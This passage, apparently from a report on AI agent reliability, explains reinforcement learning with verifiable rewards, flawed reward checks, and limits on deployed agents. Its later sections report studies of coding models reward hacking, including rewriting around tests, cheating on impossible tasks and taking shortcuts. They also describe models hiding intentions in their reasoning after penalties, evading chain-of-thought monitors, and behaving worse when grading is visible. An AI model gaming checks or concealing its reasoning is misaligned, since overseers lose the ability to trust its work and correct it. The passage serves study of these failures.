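The best evidence against a growing gap comes from *GDPval*, where professionals judged the work. GPT-5, released in August 2025, matched or beat the human expert in 38.8% of comparisons. In December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 70.9% for the newer model. This shows that performance can improve very quickly on work that only people can grade. METR's study of code maintainers, described earlier, also found only weak evidence that their verdicts were improving more slowly than test scores.

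This doesn't settle the question. The *GDPval* tasks were much less open-ended than a research project, since they came with clear instructions and any files needed, and asked for one finished product. OpenAI was also evaluating its own models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to repeat their research experiment regularly with newer models and scaffolds, which would show whether the reviewers' verdicts are changing.

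## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers can also use tests, answer keys and proof checkers to train an agent's model before the agent runs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that these checks can score. If the training goes well, the model makes fewer of the mistakes that the checks would have caught.

### One round of training

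Training starts from a base model, which has so far learned only to continue text. One round has four stages:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the rest of the group.
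4. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens in better-scored answers become a little more likely, and those in worse-scored answers a little less likely.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns the comparison in stage 3 into a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. A right answer has a larger advantage when right answers are rarer, reaching +2.65 if only one of the eight is right.

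If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. That is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.01. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most need a new way of reasoning therefore provide no signal. For Kimi-Dev, the bug-fixing model described earlier, Yang and colleagues set aside every problem that the model failed in all 16 attempts, and brought some back once the model had improved.

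### DeepSeek-R1

In the best-documented case, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model, without showing it any worked solutions. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. A program rewarded correct answers, checking maths against a key and running code against test cases. A second, simpler reward went to answers that kept the reasoning separate from the final result, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

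Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest level of another set of maths problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

In one published example, R1-Zero was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice, reached an awkward fourth-degree equation, then went back to the original equation and started again. Nobody had trained it on examples of backtracking. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit because answers that included it were right more often.

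"Emerged" slightly overstates this, though. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it had probably seen careful reasoning before reinforcement learning. Words like "Wait" also seem to matter less than what follows them. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, inserted such words into a base model's answers by fixed rules, they did not get the same benefit as when the trained model made its own choices. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that it was premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model.

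R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the released model, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It could not use tools, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software because running the tests took too long.

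R1 had a rating of 2029 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's September 2026 model has a rating of 3471 and scores 90.9%. It also solves 74.2% of tasks in version 1.1 of DeepSWE, which requires an agent that can use tools. The newer model differs from R1 in far more than its reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement.

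### From single answers to whole runs

The simplest way to train a model on an agent's run is to treat the whole run as one long answer. The scaffold completes several runs of the same task, a check scores the final state of the files after each one, and each run's advantage applies to every token the model wrote in that run.

Full runs are slow and expensive, so early work on software trained models on smaller pieces of the task. *SWE-RL* (2025) gave a model a bug report and the relevant code, and scored its patch by how closely it resembled the developers' own. This scoring doesn't require running any code, but resemblance is a poor measure of correctness. For the username bug, a patch that repairs only one of the two faulty patterns would score well because it looks very much like the real fix, while a correct patch written in a different style would score badly. The resulting model still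 resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified in a pipeline like Agentless, though it had 500 patches per issue to choose from.

Yang and colleagues trained Kimi-Dev with rewards based on test results instead of resemblance. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests for the issue, and 0 otherwise. The same model also learned to write tests, and a test earned its reward if it failed on the original code and passed after the developers' repair. Some bad tests still earned the reward because they did not cover enough of the bug.

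Kimi-Dev was trained on pipeline stages first because training on whole runs often became unstable once runs exceeded a few dozen steps. An agent that starts from a general model may also get stuck repeating the same actions, leaving few successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning covered only the editing stage because earlier training had already made the model good at finding the right files. The model later learned to work as an agent by imitating recorded runs. Kimi-Dev is therefore good evidence that skills learned in separate stages carry over to an agent, but it is not an example of reinforcement learning on whole runs.

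Composer 2, from the coding-tool company Cursor, is such a case. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor took an existing open model, trained it further on code, and then had it practise in the same scaffold that customers use. When a practice run exceeds the context window, the model summarises its own history and continues. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so training makes summaries that omit something important less likely. Cursor reports fewer errors than with compaction by a separate prompt, which is encouraging given how much agents lost to compaction in the experiments described earlier.

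Cursor also subtracts a little from the reward of runs that take longer, but dividing by the standard deviation, as the GRPO formula does, can exaggerate this small penalty. Suppose eight runs are correct, but seven score 1.00 and a slightly longer one scores 0.99. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the longer run an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong run of the eight. Cursor avoids this by subtracting the mean without dividing.

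Cursor's Composer 2 still developed some odd behaviours, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added rewards to discourage them as they appeared. The model scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark in several programming languages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes another model trained on long agent runs, using methods aimed at planning and self-correction.

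### Which step deserves the credit

Giving every token in a run the same advantage becomes cruder as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, describes agent runs of 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup on SWE-bench, the average run had about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the third turn ruins a run of that length, the dozens of sensible turns after it receive the same penalty.

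These mistakes tend to cancel out over many runs, because a useful action turns up more often in runs that succeed. But if an action raises the chance of success only from 50% to 55%, it takes about 760 runs with the action and as many without it to distinguish the effect from chance at the usual 95% level.

Step-level rewards score each action separately, with the aim of speeding up learning. It is hard to know which actions were good, though. A test suite can check a finished patch, but not whether opening a particular file at step 12 was sensible. A model can score the steps, but it may make errors that training will then reinforce. Another option is to compare the outcomes of different actions taken in similar situations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *AdaStep* that such comparisons are noisy, because the outcome also depends on everything the agent did afterwards. Their method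 uses the step-level estimate only to the extent that the action itself seems to explain the differences in outcome, and otherwise relies on the result of the whole run.

The cleanest test of an action's effect is to return to the moment before it, try two alternatives, finish the run many times from each, and compare the success rates. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate if everything else that affects the outcome is the same in both branches. As with tree search over patches, this requires restoring more than the text of the conversation.

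*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that the benefit of step-level rewards depends on their quality. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, a program can calculate exactly how good every move is. Rewards based on these values made the trained agent much better when it had few turns. On a benchmark of tool calls, where nobody can calculate the value of a step, methods with step-level signals did no better than rewarding the final outcome. Most real work is more like the tool-call benchmark, which helps explain why Kimi-Dev's reward depended only on the outcome and why Composer 2 spreads a single final reward over the whole run.

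### New abilities or more dependable ones

Researchers disagree about what this training changes. It may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only make the model more likely to use the right one of several approaches it already had.

Comparing pass@k before and after training can help to distinguish these. Imagine a test with two problems:

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
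|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the success rate, yet the model can now solve only one of the problems, however often it tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

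A model can guess the right number by luck if it has enough attempts, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25, at least one solution contained valid reasoning. Programming problems are also nearly impossible to pass by guessing. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the small model's results at every number of attempts.

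Zhang and colleagues measured how little of a base model's output has to change to recover most of the gains from reinforcement learning. The training had raised a small model's success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% on its own. A borrowed token can redirect everything that follows, so the trained model's influence was greater than 4% suggests. But the base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once a few key choices had been made for it. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model only 61.4%, so training had made the model's answers less varied.

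Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities, particularly when a task combines several skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions such as f and g but held back the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning could then help the models learn the combination. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found the same when models had to combine facts they remembered with facts in the prompt, but only if they had already mastered each skill separately. Having the separate skills is not enough, however. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that practised single insertions or deletions gained little or nothing on tasks that mixed the two, while models that practised mixed tasks improved on both kinds of task.

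Agents constantly have to combine skills, so training might affect them differently. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81. This is weak evidence of improvement. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if training had no effect. On maths problems, which the training did not include, it gained three and lost three.

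The results from Zhu and colleagues are stronger. On four interactive benchmarks, covering programming, tool calls, databases and FrozenLake, their trained agents continued to outperform the base model as the number of attempts grew. Cursor likewise reports that both the average result and the best of several runs improved throughout Composer 2's training.

Both sides can be right about tasks with many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model chooses correctly half the time at each one. Its chance of completing the task is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so it would almost certainly fail 256 times in a row. If training raises the probability of a correct choice to 0.95 per step, the agent completes the task 36% of the time. Training has only made an existing choice more likely at each step, but it has also given the agent a new ability to complete the whole task, which matters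 more to a user. On maths problems that need only one answer, the evidence for smaller models still favours Yue and colleagues, though longer training on better-chosen problems may change that.

### What better recovery means for reliability

Training agents improves some steps more than others, whereas that calculation assumed it improved every step equally. Zhu and colleagues put a base model and its trained version in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. But when the researchers had just inserted a mistake, it was better about two-thirds of the time. From that point, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

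So the training mainly taught the model to recover. Recovery takes extra steps, and when the researchers allowed only a few turns, the trained agent's lead shrank and on some tasks disappeared. A scaffold with a tight step limit may therefore throw away much of what the training achieved. Varying the limit during training reduced the problem. Recovery is also useless after an action that cannot be undone, such as a payment, and there the quality of each single step is what counts. (These were small models, so the balance could be different in the largest ones.)

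The dispute over pass@k also matters for reliability. If training mostly concentrates a model on approaches it already had, it turns something like Agent A from the first section into something more like Agent B. In the two-problem example, the average chance of five successes in a row (pass^5) rises from 0.1% to about 30%, which is a great improvement for unsupervised work. But retries don't help with the remaining failures, so progress on them requires a better base model, distillation or different practice problems. A user who has a perfect checker and can run hundreds of attempts might prefer the model from before the training.

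If training does add abilities, a task an agent has always failed may become possible after an update. Engineers who keep a list of tasks their agent can't do would then need to retest those tasks with each new model.

### What training cannot supply

Training can build habits into a model, such as planning, noticing an error and going back to fix it, but facts about the particular situation have to come from outside. For example, a model might learn through practice exactly what `$` matches in a Python regular expression, but the agent still has to open the file to find out whether this copy of Django has one faulty pattern or two.

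R1 solved 97.3% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, but correctly answered only 30.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, which asks for little-known facts. A model can't work out someone's date of birth by reasoning, nor anything that changes, such as a price or the contents of a customer's account. Training can at least make a model better at using what it looks up. In the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the improvement came mostly from how the agent combined the information it had found, and much less from what it searched for.

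Training also doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. The check that supplied the reward ran on practice problems, and it doesn't run on new ones unless engineers add it to the scaffold. At a success rate of 97.3%, about one answer in 37 is wrong, and the rate doesn't identify which one. Other sources of reliability are therefore still useful after training. For example, a majority vote of 16 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

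However, repeating the check used in training may add little. Suppose 10% of a model's patches are wrong, and the tests miss a tenth of those. If training removed only the kinds of mistake that the tests catch, and removed all of them, 1% of patches would still be wrong, and the same tests would catch none of them. Real training is never that thorough, but engineers should still prefer a final check that differs from the one used in training. Engineers outside the company that trained the model may not know which check it used.

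### Tasks without an automatic check

If good reasoning habits carry over between subjects, training a model on maths and code might also improve its essays, advice and business plans. The best evidence on this comes from tests that DeepSeek ran at each stage of R1's development.

| Benchmark | After examples of readable reasoning | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | After training on mixed examples | After reinforcement learning with preference rewards |
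|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning produced large gains in maths, exam questions and code. On open-ended requests, where another model compares the replies, one of two scores rose by 6 points and the other fell by 4. Both scores rose sharply only in the last stage, when DeepSeek added a reward model, trained to predict which reply people would prefer. So the reasoning skills carried over well to other questions with definite answers, but barely to requests where the quality of a reply is a matter of taste.

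Even the final jump may overstate the improvement. DeepSeek trained its reward model on preference judgments from another of its models, which it prompted in ArenaHard's format. R1 may have partly learned to write answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

Results on transfer between checkable tasks are mixed. *SWE-RL* reports that a model trained only on software history also became better at general reasoning. Zhai and colleagues found that practice with a search tool did not change a model's maths performance, though they used only 200 training questions.

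All of this evidence is from small models or from early 2025. The *GDPval* comparisons showed that more recent models have improved quickly on professional tasks that only people can grade. But companies rarely publish results for each stage of training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice on checkable problems and how much from rewards based on human or model judgement. DeepSeek used the preference reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 rounds, because with longer training the model could exploit the reward model's flaws.

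## When the training reward is wrong

A model can learn to exploit errors in tests and answer keys, as well as flaws in reward models. An error in a final check lets through one bad patch, but the same error in a training reward changes the model and can affect everything it does afterwards.

### How a wrong score changes the model

In the earlier group of eight answers to one problem, two are right. A correct check gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73. If the check also accepts one of the six wrong answers, all three accepted answers get +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong one as strongly as the right ones. If the check instead rejects one of the two right answers, that answer gets −0.38, and training makes it less likely.

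False accepts do the most damage on hard problems. If all eight answers are wrong and the check rejects them all, the model learns nothing from the problem. If the check accepts one by mistake, that answer gets +2.65, and everything the model learns from the problem comes from that mistake.

### Random errors and systematic gaps

Let a and f again be the shares of right and wrong answers that a check passes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that when errors are random, the direction of learning depends on

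J = a − f

If J is positive, right answers become more common. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. In this theory, a smaller positive J slows learning but does not change the final result.

Systematic errors can affect training very differently from random ones. Suppose a check passes 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, so J is 0.80. If the errors are random, any particular mistake passes only 15% of the time, and training discourages it. But suppose the 15% consists entirely of one kind of mistake, which always passes. That mistake receives an average reward of 1, slightly more than the 0.95 for a right answer. As it becomes more common, it makes up a larger share of the wrong answers, so f rises towards 1 and J eventually falls below zero. An engineer who measured only the error rates before training could not have told the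 two checks apart.

Experiments support the distinction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors, and the table gives some of the results.

| Error in the check | Accuracy without the error | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores on a random 40% of maths questions | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Random errors on programming tasks (J = 0.3), mostly false rejects | 20.8% | 16.0% |
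| The same J, mostly false accepts | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| A maths checker's natural false rejects | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Accepts any answer that begins with "Certainly" | 85.6% | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains the word "python" | 85.6% | 0.6% |

The last two rows come from arithmetic tasks in which Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in the check. Such a flaw does little harm if the model never finds it, or if exploiting it is rewarded too rarely. When a planted keyword worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

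Flaws that arise naturally in a reward can be just as destructive. In one experiment that used a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs shrank to a stock opening phrase with no answer after it, because the judge accepted the phrase.

Random errors can also be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had the wrong score, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Training runs also have limited budgets, so a model that learns more slowly may never catch up.

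False accepts do more harm than false rejects at the same J, which is a reason to prefer a strict check. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps the rule-based checker and uses a small language model to recheck the answers it rejects. The training procedure can then estimate how many rejections were mistaken and correct for them. Gupta and Joshi report that this gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rules alone.

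Most of this evidence comes from small models on maths problems, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. That matters because Qwen models can improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. Random rewards raised one model's score on a standard maths benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The model could also complete over half of the benchmark's problems from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of flawed checks on long agent runs, where a model has more to exploit.

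### Reward hacking on coding tasks

Reward hacking means scoring well on the check without doing the task. A coding agent has more opportunities for this than a model that only answers questions, because it can often see the tests and change the files around them.

Cheating is hard to measure because an agent can pass the tests with or without it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that the tests contradict the description. For the username bug, the description might tell the agent to reject a name with a line break while the test requires Django to accept it. No patch can satisfy both, so every pass counts as cheating. An honest agent would fail the test and, ideally, point out the contradiction. Frontier models of 2025 cheated often, and stronger ones generally cheated more.

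*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks that an agent can complete honestly but that also offer a shortcut, such as skipping a verification step. Gupta and Joshi report shortcut-taking rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models.

The latest figures suggest that more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other current models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more than 10% of the time.

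If an agent meets 100 independent opportunities to cheat like these, even a rate of 0.8% gives a 55% chance that it cheats at least once, and a rate of 4.1% gives a 98% chance. Ordinary tasks probably offer fewer such opportunities than a benchmark designed to provide them.

The most direct remedy is to fix the environment. In Thaman's benchmark, closing loopholes in the graders cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. Developers also have to check the data they train on before reinforcement learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 1.2% of the example runs contained cheating, yet two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

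Using a better check occasionally has limited benefit. In the experiments with planted flaws, a perfect check every tenth round turned a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required one every second round. Even then, the model kept producing the keyword.

OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in how it grades answers during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover more than reward hacking, and OpenAI also changed the pretraining data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the grading alone.

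### Does the habit spread?

A model that learns to cheat on tests might become less trustworthy in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In a later experiment, a model that learned to cheat in coding environments taken from real training then behaved worse on all six tests of misalignment.

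Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a more limited effect in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on many kinds of graded task, but when nothing suggested grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and still refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

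So the habit can spread widely or stay mostly within graded tasks, and nobody has established what determines which happens. The narrower result is still a problem for coding agents, because a repository with a visible test suite looks a lot like a graded task, and a safety test with no sign of grading could miss the habit entirely.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A reward can also be wrong even when every answer is checked correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. Training therefore favours guessing and gives no reward for expressing doubt.

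*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence, q, along with its answer, and adds a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure of how good probability forecasts are. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and only 0.20 if it claims certainty. The average reward at q = p is p², which grows with p, so the model also gains from being right more often.

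Other penalties that reward honest forecasts can fail on that last point. Suppose a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared (Brier) one, so that the model loses −ln q when it is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately invalid answer with zero confidence earns 0. On a toy prediction task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give such invalid answers, so it got nothing right but was almost perfectly calibrated. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by only about 2 percentage points on average.

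Errors in the check also affect the Brier term, because the model learns how likely its answer is to pass, which may differ from how likely it is to be right. The check described earlier passes 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, so a model that is right on 5% of hard tasks would learn to state 19% confidence on them.

Recent models produce fewer invented facts. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reports that the model's hallucination rate has fallen by more than two-thirds. The drop could come from more correct answers or from more "I don't know" responses, and a single rate can't separate the two. An engineer who wants to rely on a model's stated confidence would need to compare it with the model's success rate on their own tasks.

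### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models often write openly about cheating before they do it, so their reasoning is a useful place to look for it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising such thoughts during training left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intentions.

Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

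*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% fall was in the frequency of words related to hacking, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning, the frequency of those words stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

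If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would miss about four times as many shortcuts, even though a chart of suspicious words would show a big improvement.

An open plan to cheat is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but clean reasoning is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. How much weaker depends on whether training has put pressure on the reasoning. thezvi quotes Google as saying it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. This may not be enough, since *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* argues that penalizing only the final answer can also change a model's written reasoning.

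However, some evidence suggests that models would find it difficult to deliberately conceal their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests that told models to reason under a restriction, such as avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking managed it only 0.3% of the time in long reasoning, and most models stayed below 10%. The tests are weaker evidence about concealment that training has built up gradually, and Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better than other models at controlling its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

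### Keeping a check out of training

A rising reward can mean the model is getting better at the task or better at exploiting the check, and you can't tell which from the reward alone. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak programming tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged. In another, the training procedure rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 rounds, while the reward kept rising.

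Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. They also recommend measuring how often the check wrongly accepts or rejects the model's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training, because the model's mistakes change as it trains.

The separate check needs to be different in kind from the training reward. In one study, researchers trained a model against reasoning models acting as judges, then evaluated it with another, supposedly more reliable judge. The model learned to write answers that this judge also overrated, and it reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

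Developers can also make a separate check less useful by using it to choose between training runs. Suppose 20% of runs produce a model that cheats, the evaluation catches 90% of those, and the developers start again whenever it does. About 2.4% of the models they accept will still cheat, in ways that repeating the evaluation would not catch. People who read a random sample of those models' work might notice the cheating.

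## Human approval and limits on what an agent may do

However carefully developers test and train an agent, some of its mistakes will get through. Engineers can still limit how much damage those mistakes do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* uses a simple measure of risk:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

Suppose a shop's agent overpays some of its refunds. In 99 mistakes out of 100 it pays £20 too much, and in the other it adds two zeros to a £40 refund and pays £4,000. The average loss per mistake is £59.40. If the payment system refuses any refund above £100, the average falls to £19.80. The cap removes two-thirds of the loss by stopping one mistake in 100.

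### One refund, limit by limit

Suppose a customer writes that a £40 lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order with read-only access, so it can see the records but not change them. If it opens the wrong order, it has not yet damaged anything.

An agent needs permission to issue a refund, but that permission can be narrow. The refund tool might accept only an order number and an amount, send money only to the card used for the purchase, and reject amounts above the purchase price. The agent then cannot send money to a stranger, even if the model tries to follow instructions in a malicious email. The payment system has to enforce these rules, because a model may not follow a rule that exists only in its prompt.

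Before the agent handles real money, engineers can test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with invented customers and a copy of the payment system. In real use, the tool can first do a dry run, which shows what the refund would do without paying it. A program can then check the proposed £40 refund against the order.

If the connection drops after the agent sends the refund but before a reply arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the customer has the money, and a second attempt might pay another £40. Nowaczyk recommends attaching an idempotency token, a unique code that lets the payment system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The scaffold has to reuse the code for the retry, since the payment system would treat a new code as a new refund.

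Some mistakes can be undone. If the shop holds each refund for an hour, it can cancel a wrong one during that time. Once the shop has sent the money, it needs a compensating action, such as asking the customer to return it, which may not work.

An agent stuck in a loop could pay 500 correct-looking refunds of £40, or £20,000 in total, without exceeding a cap on single refunds. A daily spending limit would stop the payments, and a limit on steps would keep the agent from working on one email for hours.

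Finally, the scaffold can send unusual refunds to a person for approval. This can prevent an error altogether, but only if the person notices it. The other limits work even when nobody is paying attention, though they also delay some legitimate refunds.

### What deployed agents looked like in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how organisations use such limits. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. The survey results below cover the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

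| Finding | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers set the workflow in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team used a model trained by reinforcement learning for its task | 1 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent runs fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People evaluate the output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
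| A model judges the output | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Rules check the output | 42% | 31 survey answers |

The reinforcement learning figure refers to extra training for a particular job. Most teams used commercial models as they were, including OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model already trained with reinforcement learning. Teams said that training a model themselves took a lot of work, and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

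One typical agent helped clinicians get insurers' approval for treatments. It looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed the medical need, then identified risks. The model had some freedom within each step but could not change the order of the steps. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

Other teams limited what their agents could access. One agent diagnosed faults in live software but could only read data and write bug reports, which engineers then acted on. Another had the same permissions as the employee using it. About half of the surveyed systems served an organisation's own staff, and interviewed teams said they deployed internally first because errors there did less harm and experts were nearby. Two-thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a check.

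The 74% figure also covers experts who graded outputs during development, so it does not mean that people approved every action in three-quarters of systems. In the interviews, every team with a model judge combined it with human review. Some sent experts the judge's low-confidence cases and a random sample of the others. The random sample helps reveal errors that the judge makes with confidence.

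The sample was not random. Pan and colleagues started with teams they knew through professional contacts, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They advertised the survey through Berkeley-connected events and social networks, and respondents could skip any question. The 74% figure is based on only 31 answers, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The study also left out failed deployments, so it can't show whether tight limits made the successful ones succeed. Pan and colleagues present their results as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

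### Signs of greater autonomy in 2026

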